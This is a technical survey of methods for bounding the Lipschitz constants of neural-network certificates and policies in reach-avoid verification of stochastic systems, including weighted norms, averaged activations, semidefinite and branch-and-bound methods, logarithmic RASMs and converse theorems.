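The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of the functions' Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof. Szegedy and co-authors proposed the product bound in 2014 to study how small changes to an image can mislead a classifier, and Žikelić and colleagues used it in the first RASM verifier.

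The certificate of the running example can also be written as a network with three weight matrices. The first hidden layer computes max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The second adds them to get |x| and outputs |x| and max(|x|−1, 0). The last layer adds the first of these to 10.25 times the second. The matrices are

A₁ = (1, −1) as a column, A₂ = the 2×2 matrix of ones, A₃ = (1, 10.25).

Their norms are 2, 2 and 10.25, so the product is 41. The true constant is 11.25. With L_V = 41, the check in the previous section would need 436 cells instead of 122.

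The product is loose because each norm is the worst case for one layer, and these worst cases usually cannot happen together. The norm of A₁ includes the responses of both neurons in the first layer, although only one is active at any x. The norm of A₂ is for a change that reaches both neurons in the second layer equally, while the norm of A₃ is for a change that goes entirely through the neuron with weight 10.25.

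The gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant can be far larger. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x but has a product bound of 1,000,000. They also cite published networks whose product bounds were too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

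The activation function can also make the bound looser than necessary. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, but Luo and colleagues found that earlier work used 1. That is still valid, but it multiplies the product by an unnecessary factor of four for every sigmoid layer.

### Exact computation is NP-hard

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among these regions. Within a region, each neuron stays either on (positive input) or off. A network with 384 hidden neurons has 2³⁸⁴ conceivable on-off patterns. Most of them never occur, but it is difficult to determine which ones do.

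Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. This holds even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025). Computing the constant exactly may still be feasible for a particular small network.

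Searching for the steepest point by gradient ascent is quick, but it gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the search may miss the steepest region. A lower bound cannot support a proof, though it is useful for measuring how loose an upper bound might be.

### Weighted norms

The ordinary 1-norm treats all neurons in a layer as equally important. In the running certificate, however, the second neuron of the second layer affects the output 10.25 times as much as the first. Badings and colleagues take this into account by giving each layer a weighted 1-norm,

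‖h‖_w = w₁|h₁| + w₂|h₂| + … ,

with positive weights of which the largest is 1. If a matrix A maps a layer with weights w to a layer with weights v, its norm becomes

‖A‖ = max over columns j of (1/w_j) · Σᵢ vᵢ|A_ij|.

The product of these norms is a Lipschitz bound for any choice of weights. If the output weights are all 1, it is also a bound in the ordinary 1-norm, because input weights of at most 1 cannot increase the measured input distance.

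One backward pass through the network finds the best weights:

1. Set every output weight to 1.
2. For the last matrix, add up each column's absolute values, multiplied by the output weights. Call the sums s_j and the largest of them K_n.
3. Set the weight of neuron j in the layer before to s_j/K_n. Every column now attains the same maximum, so none of the weights is larger than it needs to be.
4. Repeat for the matrices A_{n−1}, …, A₁. The bound is K_n·…·K₁.

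In the running certificate, A₃ gives K₃ = 10.25 and the weights 1/10.25 ≈ 0.098 and 1. The weighted column sums of A₂ are both 1.098, so K₂ = 1.098 and the weights in the first layer are both 1. A₁ gives K₁ = 2. The product K₁K₂K₃ is 22.5, a little over half of the plain product.

The resulting bound equals the largest column sum of |A_n|·…·|A₁|, where |A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Each entry of this matrix product sums the absolute contributions of all paths from one input to one output. Badings and colleagues prove that no other weights give a smaller product of norms, which also follows from the closed form. For any weights, s_j is by definition at most ‖A_ℓ‖·w_j for every column. Chaining these inequalities from the output back to the input shows that the product of weighted norms is at least as large as the largest column sum.

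For ReLU networks, choosing weights is equivalent to rescaling neurons. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but changes the product bound. For the Euclidean norm, Kuang and colleagues search for good scales with a numerical optimiser. This reduced the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds for a three-layer network of width 100 trained on images of handwritten digits. For the 1-norm, the backward pass computes the best scales directly.

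The backward pass also produces weights for the input coordinates. For example, velocity gets a small weight if the certificate is much less sensitive to velocity than to position. The verifier discards these weights because the formula for K uses only the single number L_V.

### Averaged activations

Weighted norms ignore the signs of the matrix entries, so they cannot detect contributions that cancel. Badings and colleagues recover some of this cancellation by extending a result of Combettes and Pesquet to weighted norms. The idea is to split ReLU into a linear part and a remainder:

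ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

In a network with two weight matrices, the linear half of the activation turns the network into a single matrix A₂A₁, in which positive and negative entries can cancel before anyone takes a norm. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, so the other half obeys the usual product bound. Adding the two halves gives

L ≤ ½·(‖A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖·‖A₁‖).

This bound is never larger than the product, because ‖A₂A₁‖ ≤ ‖A₂‖·‖A₁‖. It applies to any activation function R with a slope between 0 and 1, including tanh and the sigmoid, since 2R(x) − x then has a slope between −1 and 1.

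Kuang and colleagues use the function R(μx) − R(λx), with μ > λ > 0, to explain why restricting the slope of R to between 0 and 1 gives a tighter bound. If R is the identity, the two terms partly cancel and the Lipschitz constant is μ − λ. If the slope of R can be anything between −1 and 1, the constant may be as large as μ + λ. For slopes between 0 and 1, the best general bound is μ, which is exactly what the averaged formula gives, since ½·((μ − λ) + (μ + λ)) = μ.

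With three matrices, there are two layers of activations to split, which gives four terms:

L ≤ ¼·(‖A₃A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₃A₂‖·‖A₁‖ + ‖A₃‖·‖A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₃‖·‖A₂‖·‖A₁‖).

For n matrices, the bound is the average of 2^(n−1) terms, one for each way of cutting the sequence A_n, …, A₁ into consecutive blocks. Each term is the product of the norms of its blocks. The benchmark networks have four matrices and therefore eight terms.

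The bound has exponentially many terms, but it is practical to compute even for deep networks. Let T₀ = 1 and let T_k be the sum over all j < k of ‖A_k·…·A_{j+1}‖·T_j. The bound is then T_n/2^(n−1), and computing it takes only n(n+1)/2 matrix norms, or ten for four matrices.

In the running certificate, the entries 1 and −1 of A₁ cancel, so A₂A₁ is zero and the first and third terms vanish. A₃A₂ equals (11.25, 11.25), so the second term is 11.25 × 2 = 22.5. The fourth term is the plain product, 41. The average is 63.5/4 = 15.875. With weighted norms, the fourth term falls to 22.5 and the average to 45/4 = 11.25, which is the exact constant.

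### The exact result is luck

The table compares the bounds for the running certificate and three other small ReLU networks. The second network is the example Badings and colleagues use to illustrate their method.

| Network | Product | Weighted | Averaged | Both | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running certificate | 41 | 22.5 | 15.875 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
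| Running certificate with −10.25 instead of 10.25 | 41 | 22.5 | 14.875 | 10.25 | 9.25 |
| ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, combining the two methods gives a worse bound than averaging alone because the backward pass minimises the product rather than the averaged sum. An input weight below 1 can inflate terms such as ‖A₂A₁‖. Resetting the input weights to 1 before averaging gives a bound of 3 here and never increases the bound in the ordinary 1-norm. For deeper networks, a program can compute the averaged bound with and without weights and keep the smaller bound, since both are valid.

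In a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, neuron i contributes a slope of aᵢbᵢ when it is on, where bᵢ is its input weight and aᵢ its output weight. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The averaged, weighted bound equals the larger of P and N. It is exact if some input switches on all the neurons that make up the larger total and none of those that make up the other. The running certificate can be written with a single hidden layer of four neurons, and any x above 1 meets this condition. In a trained network with hundreds of neurons, such an input is unlikely to exist.

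Whether it exists depends on the biases, which none of these formulas use. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x + bᵢ) in each of d neurons, then add half of the outputs and subtract the other half. If all the biases are equal, the outputs cancel and the function is zero. If the added neurons switch on before the subtracted ones, the slope reaches d/2. The weights are the same in both cases, so a bound computed only from the weights must be at least d/2 in both. Kuang and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind, proportional to the width of the layer, exists for both ReLU and tanh. In deep networks, such gaps can multiply from layer to layer.

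### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and co-authors introduced in 2019, applies the restriction on slopes to each neuron separately. Suppose a neuron's input changes by u and its output by h. If the slope is always between 0 and 1, h lies between 0 and u, so h·(u − h) ≥ 0. Choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron i and add up these inequalities. Then L is a Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm if

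‖Δy‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ·hᵢ·(uᵢ − hᵢ) ≤ L²·‖Δx‖²

for all possible values of the input change Δx and the neuron changes hᵢ. In the real network the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves ‖Δy‖ ≤ L·‖Δx‖.

The output change Δy and the changes uᵢ are linear functions of Δx and the hᵢ. The condition therefore requires a certain symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest L is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist.

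*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result is generally not the exact Lipschitz constant. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, the optimum is again the larger of P and N, which equals the averaged, weighted bound. On larger networks, LipSDP can give a tighter bound because it optimises all the multipliers together. LipSDP also ignores the biases.

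A verifier should use the version described here, which has a separate multiplier for each neuron. The original paper also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, but later work found counterexamples to that version. To avoid this problem, ul Abdeen and colleagues keep the multipliers separate.

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every neuron, which makes large networks expensive. Several later methods reduce the cost. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, review three of them:

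- ECLipsE works through the layers in order. It solves one small semidefinite program for each layer and passes a matrix on to the next. Its bounds are nearly as tight as those of LipSDP.
- ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small program with a formula that gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier. It is much faster but usually looser.
- EP-LipSDP rewrites the whole problem in terms of eigenvalues, so that gradient-based methods can solve it with less memory. Its optimum is the same as that of LipSDP.

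Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition give a valid bound, so ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast are sound even though they do not find the best ones. Numerical solvers satisfy such conditions only up to a small tolerance, so a verifier must check the final matrix, accounting for rounding errors.

The gain over simpler methods can be modest. On the handwritten-digit network where rescaling gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, Kuang and colleagues obtained 17.88 from ECLipsE in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved just over half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. They also report that the difference nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, a common type that adjusts the step size for each weight. Badings and colleagues train with one of these, Adam, so a semidefinite bound might not help much on their networks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

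### Local bounds

All the bounds so far are global, meaning they hold for every pair of inputs. A local bound holds only within a chosen region, and it can be much smaller because many neurons are always on or always off there.

Bound propagation computes local bounds with the interval arithmetic of IBP. A first pass finds an interval for the input of each neuron. A ReLU neuron whose interval is entirely positive has slope 1 throughout the region, and one whose interval is entirely negative has slope 0. The remaining neurons have a slope in the interval [0, 1]. A second pass multiplies the weight matrices by these slope intervals to obtain an interval for every partial derivative of the network.

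In the running certificate, the neuron max(−x, 0) is off on the region from 0 to 1. The interval for |x| − 1 there runs from −1 to 0, so the steep neuron is off as well. The local bound is 1, compared with the global constant of 11.25. Every next state from the region that the verifier checks lies between −1 and 1. Bounds for the two halves of this interval are therefore enough to reduce the number of cells from 122 to 16, as the table in the previous section shows.

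A single IBP call on the whole interval from −1 to 1 does not improve the bound. IBP bounds the two first-layer neurons independently, so its upper bound on |x| − 1 is 1. It therefore cannot rule out that the steep neuron is on, and the bound returns to 11.25. Kuang and colleagues describe loose bounds on large regions as a general weakness of bound propagation.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes a Lipschitz bound over a ball of inputs. The algorithm narrows the range of slopes for each neuron on that ball, then uses the narrower ranges in a small semidefinite program for each layer. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the matrix of partial derivatives at the centre, which no valid bound can go below.

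A local bound on the partial derivatives limits the difference between a function's values at two points only if the whole line segment between them lies in the region where the bound holds. For L_V, this region must contain every next state that the proof compares, including those produced by rare noise values. A verifier that uses different bounds in different parts of the state space must also repeat the computation for each part.

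### Branch and bound

LipBaB, by Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), finds the exact Lipschitz constant by repeatedly splitting the input region. It first computes an upper bound on the constant over the whole region. If some neurons may be either on or off, it splits the region according to the state of one of them and computes a new bound for each part. The largest bound among the remaining parts is always a valid upper bound for the whole network, so the user can stop the program at any time and keep the current one. Parts in which every neuron has a fixed state provide exact slopes and hence lower bounds. The number of parts can grow exponentially.

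Badings and colleagues compared LipBaB with their own combination of weighted norms and averaged activations. Their method takes 0.2 seconds the first time, mostly to compile the program, and 0.0002 seconds after that. LipBaB produces its first bound after 0.5 seconds, which is on average 40% larger than theirs, and it usually needs more than 100 seconds to find a better one.

The table gives some of their results for ρ = 0.999999, averaged over ten training runs. In the hard layout of the linear system, unsafe regions lie between the initial states and the target. These certificates are logarithms of RASMs (explained in the next section), so their Lipschitz constants are far below what a RASM would need at this threshold.

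| Network | Badings and colleagues | LipBaB, first bound | LipBaB, final bound (at most 600 s) | LipBaB, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, linear system | 83.7 | 176.8 | 106.2 | 15.2 |
| Certificate, linear system (hard layout) | 545 | 777 | 421 | 92 |
| Certificate, pendulum | 120 | 127 | 81 | 67 |
| Certificate, collision avoidance | 65.4 | 76.6 | 52.6 | 40.7 |
| Policy, linear system (hard layout) | 1.67 | 2.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
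| Policy, collision avoidance | 5.25 | 6.92 | 3.62 | 3.17 |

The exact constant lies between the last two columns. The fast bound of 545 for the hard certificate is thus 1.3 to 5.9 times that constant, and the fast bound for the pendulum certificate is 1.5 to 1.8 times the exact value. LipBaB took 435 seconds on average to find the exact constant of the hard-layout policies, and the fast bound was 1.9 times as large. On the certificates for the ordinary linear system, LipBaB's bound was still 27% above the fast one after ten minutes.

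The comparison may favour the fast method somewhat, because the training loss includes the fast bound and so pushes the networks towards weights that make it small. Kuang and colleagues found that even the plain product bound can be competitive with semidefinite methods on networks trained against it. The fast bound could be looser on networks trained in some other way.

### Which methods are fast enough for training

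The verifier needs L_π and L_V once for each new pair of networks it checks, so a slow method might be acceptable in verification. Badings and colleagues report 3 to 10 verifier iterations of about 20 seconds each on a typical benchmark. With iterations this short, taking 100 seconds to compute a better bound would be worthwhile only if the bound shortened the check considerably.

Training is much more demanding because the loss contains both Lipschitz bounds, so the learner has to recompute them after every weight update. With 120,000 stored points, batches of 4,096 and 25 passes over the data, each round of training has roughly 730 updates and needs about 1,460 bounds. Computing them takes 0.3 seconds in total at 0.0002 seconds per bound, 12 minutes at 0.5 seconds, and about 40 hours at 100 seconds. The learner also needs the derivative of each bound with respect to the weights. Automatic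 differentiation supplies it for weighted norms and averaged activations because they use only sums, products and maxima.

| Method | Norm | Cost of one bound | Suitable for every training step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Any, usually the 1-norm or Euclidean norm | One matrix norm per layer | Yes |
| Weighted norms and averaged activations | 1-norm | One backward pass and n(n+1)/2 matrix norms | Yes |
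| LipSDP | Euclidean | One large semidefinite program | No |
| EP-LipSDP | Euclidean | Many gradient steps, with less memory than LipSDP | No |
| ECLipsE | Euclidean | One small semidefinite program per layer | No |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Euclidean | One formula per layer | Yes |
| Bound propagation | Any | Two passes through the network per region | Yes, for a few regions |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Euclidean | One small semidefinite program per layer and region | Only a variant that uses formulas instead |
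| LipBaB | Any p-norm | Exponential in the worst case | No |

Ul Abdeen and colleagues state that the computation for the semidefinite step in their LipSDP-based training method scales with the cube of the number of neurons, whereas Xu and Sivaranjani state that LipSDP's computation grows exponentially with the number of layers. The cubic estimate is closer to the truth because standard solvers handle semidefinite programs in polynomial time. Even with cubic growth, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the computation by eight.

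### Converting Euclidean bounds to the 1-norm

RASM verifiers measure distances in the 1-norm, while LipSDP and its successors give Euclidean bounds. Let L₂ be a Euclidean bound for a network with m outputs. The 1-norm of the output change is at most √m times its Euclidean norm, and the Euclidean norm of the input change is at most its 1-norm. So √m·L₂ is a valid bound in the 1-norm.

A certificate has one output, so m = 1 and L₂ is valid as it stands, though it may be larger than necessary. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ has constant 1 in the 1-norm but √2 in the Euclidean norm. With d inputs, the exact Euclidean constant can be up to √d times the exact 1-norm constant. For a policy with m outputs, converting the output norm can add a factor of √m, so the total loss can reach √(d·m). This is 2 for two state variables and two actions, and about 2.8 for the four-dimensional drone with two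 actions. Such a loss could easily cancel the advantage of a semidefinite bound over the fast bound.

The verifier can avoid the conversion by using the Euclidean norm throughout. A cell with half-width τ/d has 1-norm radius τ and Euclidean radius τ/√d. If L₁ and L₂ are the exact Lipschitz constants of the certificate's value after one step in the 1-norm and the Euclidean norm, then L₂ is at most √d·L₁, so the Euclidean margin L₂·τ/√d is at most the 1-norm margin L₁·τ. This guarantee does not extend to K, because K multiplies separate bounds for the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, and each bound may be looser in one norm than in the other. The verifier would also need new Euclidean bounds for the dynamics.

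## How the choice of certificate affects the Lipschitz constant

Better algorithms bring the computed bound closer to a certificate's true Lipschitz constant, but no valid bound can go below it. For a RASM, the true constant must be large when the threshold ρ is high. Badings and co-authors avoid this by training the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM.

### High thresholds force steep certificates

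Take any initial state and any unsafe state. A RASM is at most 1 at the initial state and at least 1/(1−ρ) at the unsafe one, so it rises by at least 1/(1−ρ) − 1 over the distance between them. For the closest such pair, this gives the lower bound of Badings and colleagues:

L_V ≥ (1/(1−ρ) − 1) / dist(initial, unsafe),

where dist is the smallest 1-norm distance between the two sets. In the running example this distance is 0.8, so L_V is at least 11.25 for ρ = 0.9 and about 1.25 million for ρ = 0.999999. The hand-built certificate attains the bound exactly, so this system has no flatter RASM.

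Rescaling V does not make the verifier's test easier to pass. The test compares the expected decrease in V with τK, and dividing V by 1,000 divides both by 1,000. At an initial state V lies between 0 and 1, so its expected value cannot fall by more than 1. A cell that contains an initial state outside the target can therefore pass only if τ is below 1/K. For fixed dynamics and a fixed policy, the smallest possible K grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−ρ), so reducing the allowed failure probability, 1−ρ, to a tenth requires cells about a tenth as wide.

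### Logarithmic RASMs

A continuous function V, which may take negative values, is a logarithmic RASM, or logRASM, if it satisfies these conditions:

- Initial condition: V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- Safety condition: V(x) ≥ log(1/(1−ρ)) at every unsafe state.
- Expected decrease condition: there is a number ε > 0 such that log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target with V(x) < log(1/(1−ρ)).

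The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes log(1/(1−ρ))/dist(initial, unsafe), where log is the natural logarithm. In the running example, this bound is about 17.3 for ρ = 0.999999.

The exponential W = exp(V) of a logRASM is a RASM. It is continuous and positive, and taking exponentials turns the levels 0 and log(1/(1−ρ)) into 1 and 1/(1−ρ). The decrease condition becomes

E[W(next)] ≤ e^(−ε)·W(x) = W(x) − (1 − e^(−ε))·W(x).

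This decrease is proportional to W, whereas a RASM requires a decrease of at least a fixed amount. Since V is continuous on a closed and bounded state space, it has a minimum m. W is therefore at least e^m, and the decrease is at least e^m·(1 − e^(−ε)).

Conversely, a RASM can be turned into a logRASM. A RASM V is at least ε at every state outside the target, since otherwise its expected next value would be negative. Inside the target, V may be zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Replacing V by max(V, δ), for a small δ below ε, fixes this and raises the expected next value by at most δ. The logarithm of the new function is a logRASM. A system therefore has a logRASM exactly when it has a RASM, and the two differ only in how hard they are to learn and check.

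### The test at finitely many points

The verifier checks the first two conditions with IBP, as it does for a RASM. For the third, it requires at the centre x̃ of each relevant cell that

log E[exp(V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK,

where K is the same product as before but uses the Lipschitz bound of the logRASM. As before, the certificate's next value from any other state x in the cell exceeds its next value from x̃ by at most τK under the same noise. After exponentiation this becomes a factor of e^(τK), which does not depend on the noise and comes out of the expectation:

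E[exp V(next from x)] ≤ e^(τK)·E[exp V(next from x̃)] < e^(τK)·e^(−τK)·exp(V_LB(x̃)) ≤ exp(V(x)).

The smallest margin over all cells again supplies ε.

The gain arises because the slope of the exponential function equals its value, so it is small where exp(V) is small. A verifier that treated exp(V) as an ordinary RASM would need one Lipschitz bound for all states, which would be K/(1−ρ) even if the function were capped at 1/(1−ρ). The logarithmic test instead reduces the right-hand side from exp(V_LB) to exp(V_LB − τK). This reduction is at most τK·exp(V_LB), a limit that scales with the certificate's local value. Near the initial states, where exp(V) is at most 1, the reduction is smaller than it would be under the single bound by a factor of at least 1/(1−ρ).

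Badings and colleagues illustrate this with ρ = 0.9999 and V_LB = 5. Their figures fit K = 20 and τ = 0.001, although the paper gives 20 as the larger constant K/(1−ρ). The ordinary test then requires an expected value below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. The logarithmic test requires an expected value below 145.5, only slightly less than exp(5) ≈ 148.4. The ordinary test would be this permissive only if τ were about 0.000015, more than 60 times smaller.

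### The price of the logarithm

By Jensen's inequality, log E[exp V(next)] is at least E[V(next)], so the logarithmic decrease condition is harder to satisfy than the ordinary one for the same function V. The paper mistakenly says "easier". The two sides of the inequality differ by about half the variance of V(next) when the noise changes V only a little.

The logRASM decrease condition is much stricter about rare jumps. Suppose V is 0 now and stays at 0 unless the system enters an unsafe state, which happens with probability 1 in 10,000 and raises V to log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. The expected value of V rises by only 0.0014, but log E[exp V] rises to log(101) ≈ 4.6. This strictness is justified because a system that takes such a risk even once is safe with probability at most 0.9999, which is below a required probability of 0.999999. A function with the low thresholds of a logRASM that met only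 the ordinary decrease condition would not prove the specification.

In practice the lower threshold usually matters more. The logRASMs that Badings and colleagues trained for ρ = 0.999999 take values between −20 and 75, whereas a RASM must reach 1,000,000. With logRASMs, they also verified high values of ρ that they could not verify in time with RASMs, as a later section describes.

### The running example at high thresholds

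For the running example, V(x) − 1 is a logRASM if the outer slope of V is s = log(1/(1−ρ))/0.8. It equals |x| − 1 on the initial states, which is at most 0, and reaches log(1/(1−ρ)) at |x| = 1.8. Next states from the checked region stay on the part with slope 1, so the logarithmic expectation is

0.5|x| − 1 + 0.0017,

where 0.0017 is the cost due to Jensen's inequality. The cell next to the target again sets the limit. With K = 1.5s, it passes if τ is below 0.1983/(K + 0.5).

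| Threshold ρ | Slope of the RASM | Cells | Slope of the logRASM | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.25 | 122 | 2.9 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 123.75 | 1,304 | 5.8 | 66 |
| 0.999 | 1,248.75 | about 13,100 | 8.6 | 96 |
| 0.999999 | about 1.25 million | about 13 million | 17.3 | 188 |

Each additional nine in the threshold multiplies the number of cells by about ten for the RASM and adds about 30 cells for the logRASM. The exponential of the logRASM is steeper than the hand-built RASM, with a slope that reaches about 17 million near |x| = 1.8 for ρ = 0.999999. This steepness does no harm because the logarithmic test compares ratios.

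A local Lipschitz bound would do even better here, because it needs 16 cells for the original RASM whatever the threshold. But in a system where the noise sometimes carries the state into the steep part of V, the local bound has to include that part too.

### Multiplicative RASMs

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) had already replaced the fixed decrease with a proportional one. A multiplicative RASM V satisfies E[V(next)] ≤ γ·V(x), for some γ < 1, at every state x that is outside the target and has V(x) ≤ λ, where λ = 1/(1−ρ). V must also be at least some δ > 0 everywhere outside the target. The initial and safety conditions are those of an ordinary RASM.

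The ordinary and multiplicative definitions of a RASM describe the same functions. Where the condition applies, V is at most λ, so a fall of ε is at least the fraction ε/λ of V, and an ordinary RASM is multiplicative with γ = 1 − ε/λ. Conversely, V is at least δ, so a multiplicative RASM falls by at least (1−γ)·δ and is therefore an ordinary one. The exponential of a logRASM satisfies the multiplicative condition with γ = e^(−ε), except in the boundary case V(x) = λ. Badings and co-authors added a network that outputs the logarithm of V and a grid test that makes use of it.

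Žikelić and colleagues use the proportional decrease to improve the probability bound. If no step moves the state by more than Δ, they show that the success probability is at least

1 − γ^N/λ, with N = (λ−1)/(L_V·Δ), rounded down.

V can rise by at most L_V·Δ per step, so a run needs at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ. The proportional decrease contributes a factor of γ^N over those steps.

L_V has to grow with λ, because it is at least (λ−1)/dist(initial, unsafe). N is therefore at most dist(initial, unsafe)/Δ, however large λ is, so the bound is not exponentially tighter in λ, contrary to their claim. Their numerical comparison assumes L_V = 5 and λ up to 1,000 for a robot in a 3-by-3 arena. At λ = 1,000, this would require a distance of almost 200 between the initial and unsafe states, but no two points in the arena are more than 6 apart. Even at a distance of 6, their values Δ = 0.1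 and γ = 0.99 give γ^N ≈ 0.55, which reduces the bound on the failure probability by about 45%. In the running example, a single step can be longer than the gap of 0.8, so N is 0 and the bound does not improve.

### Does a certificate exist whenever the specification holds?

When a verifier rejects every candidate, the system may not satisfy the specification, or the method may have missed a valid certificate. Converse theorems give conditions under which a certificate must exist.

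For a RASM to exist, the success probability must be strictly greater than ρ. The soundness proof gives E[V(x(σ))] ≤ V(x(0)) − ε·E[σ], and σ is at least 1 if the run starts outside the target. The failure probability is then at most (1−ρ)(1−ε), which is less than 1−ρ. A system that succeeds with probability exactly ρ from an initial state outside the target therefore meets the specification but has no RASM.

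The known converse theorems concern a different certificate, which bounds the success probability from below. It consists of a bounded function v and a discount factor γ below 1 such that:

- v(x) ≥ ρ at every initial state;
- v(x) ≤ 1 in the target, and v(x) ≤ 0 outside the safe set;
- v(x) ≤ γ·E[v(next)] at every safe state outside the target.

Applying the last inequality repeatedly gives v(x(0)) ≤ E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps until the run succeeds, and runs that never succeed contribute zero. Since E[γ^T] is at most the success probability, the certificate is sound.

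Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proved a converse for a single initial state. E[γ^T] approaches the success probability as γ approaches 1, so if that probability is strictly above ρ, E[γ^T] is a certificate for some γ below 1. For systems that almost surely either reach the target or leave the safe set, Xue showed that the success probability itself serves as the certificate, and neither the discount nor the strict margin is necessary.

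A set of initial states is harder to handle because different states may need different discount factors, and there may be no single factor below 1 that works for all of them. Cao and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2025. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) solves it for closed and bounded initial sets. It assumes that the dynamics are continuous in the state, that the safe set and the target are open, and that the success probability exceeds ρ at every initial state. Under these assumptions, if a run succeeds under some noise sequence, runs from nearby states also succeed under that sequence, at least as early. E[γ^T] therefore cannot drop suddenly as the initial state moves, although it can jump upwards. This property, called lower semicontinuity, is enough to guarantee one discount factor that works for the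 whole set.

A function with jumps is not Lipschitz continuous, so a grid check cannot use it. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) obtained a continuous certificate under stronger assumptions. The safe set and the set of states reachable from it in one step must both be bounded. The noise must also spread out the next state, so that the probability of landing in any region of sufficiently small volume is small, uniformly over the present states. Additive noise with a bounded density, as in the running example, satisfies this condition. Noise that enters only one of two coordinates violates it, because the next state lies on a line, which has zero area.

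In the new certificate, the last condition above becomes β + v(x) ≤ γ·E[v(next)] for some β > 0, and the other conditions change to match. The extra constant leads to a converse for RASMs. Let V = (1−v)/(1−ρ), with v as constructed in the proof. V is nonnegative, at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1−ρ) outside the safe set. Where V is below 1/(1−ρ), v is positive, so E[v(next)] is at least v(x) + β and V falls by at least β/(1−ρ) on average. V is therefore a RASM, provided the process stops when it leaves the safe set.

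Cao and colleagues compare the main kinds of certificate, and the later theorems fill in the last column below.

| Certificate | Main restriction | Search over polynomials | Must one exist if the success probability exceeds ρ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function and ranking supermartingale | Useless if the system always leaves the safe set eventually | Convex | Not in general |
| RASM, multiplicative RASM or logRASM | The system must stay in the state space, or stop on leaving the safe set | Not convex | Yes, under the assumptions for continuous certificates |
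| v with a discount factor γ | γ must be close to 1 | Convex for fixed γ | Yes, under the assumptions of Xue and Ong |
| v with a second function w instead of γ | w must be bounded | Convex | Yes, under the same assumptions |

The search for a RASM is not convex because the region where V has to decrease depends on V itself. This matters for polynomial certificates, which convex solvers can find, but not for neural networks, whose training is not convex anyway.

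### Existence does not guarantee a usable mesh

The continuous certificate that Xue constructs is also Lipschitz continuous. The construction starts from a certificate v that may have jumps and takes

w_j(x) = the infimum over all y of v(y) + j·‖x − y‖,

which never rises or falls faster than j per unit of distance. Shifting w_j down by a constant gives the certificate. Since all its inequalities hold with a positive margin, some finite grid would verify it if the verifier computed everything exactly.

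The theorem gives no bound on how fine this grid must be, because its proof chooses j with Egoroff's theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable j exists. The guaranteed margin ε can also be tiny. For the RASM derived above, it is less than 1−γ. If every successful run takes at least 100 steps, γ^100 must exceed ρ, so for ρ = 0.999999 the guaranteed ε is below about 0.00000001. Better certificates may exist. In the running example, the ε guaranteed by the same construction is less than 0.000001, while the hand-built RASM has ε = 0.2.

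Xue also proves that a polynomial certificate exists, because polynomials can approximate a continuous function closely enough to keep the inequalities strict. The same argument works for neural networks. However, an approximation can be close in value to the original function and still be much steeper if it has small, rapid ripples.

Even without a grid, finding a certificate can be difficult. Xue and Ong searched for polynomial certificates for a two-dimensional system whose success probability, estimated by simulation, was at least 0.8445 from every sampled initial state. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, they needed a polynomial of degree 10 to prove a success probability of 0.70 and one of degree 20 to prove 0.83. With γ = 0.9, they found none at any degree, because the target is at least seven steps away and discounting limits the probability a certificate can prove to 0.9^7, or about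 0.48.

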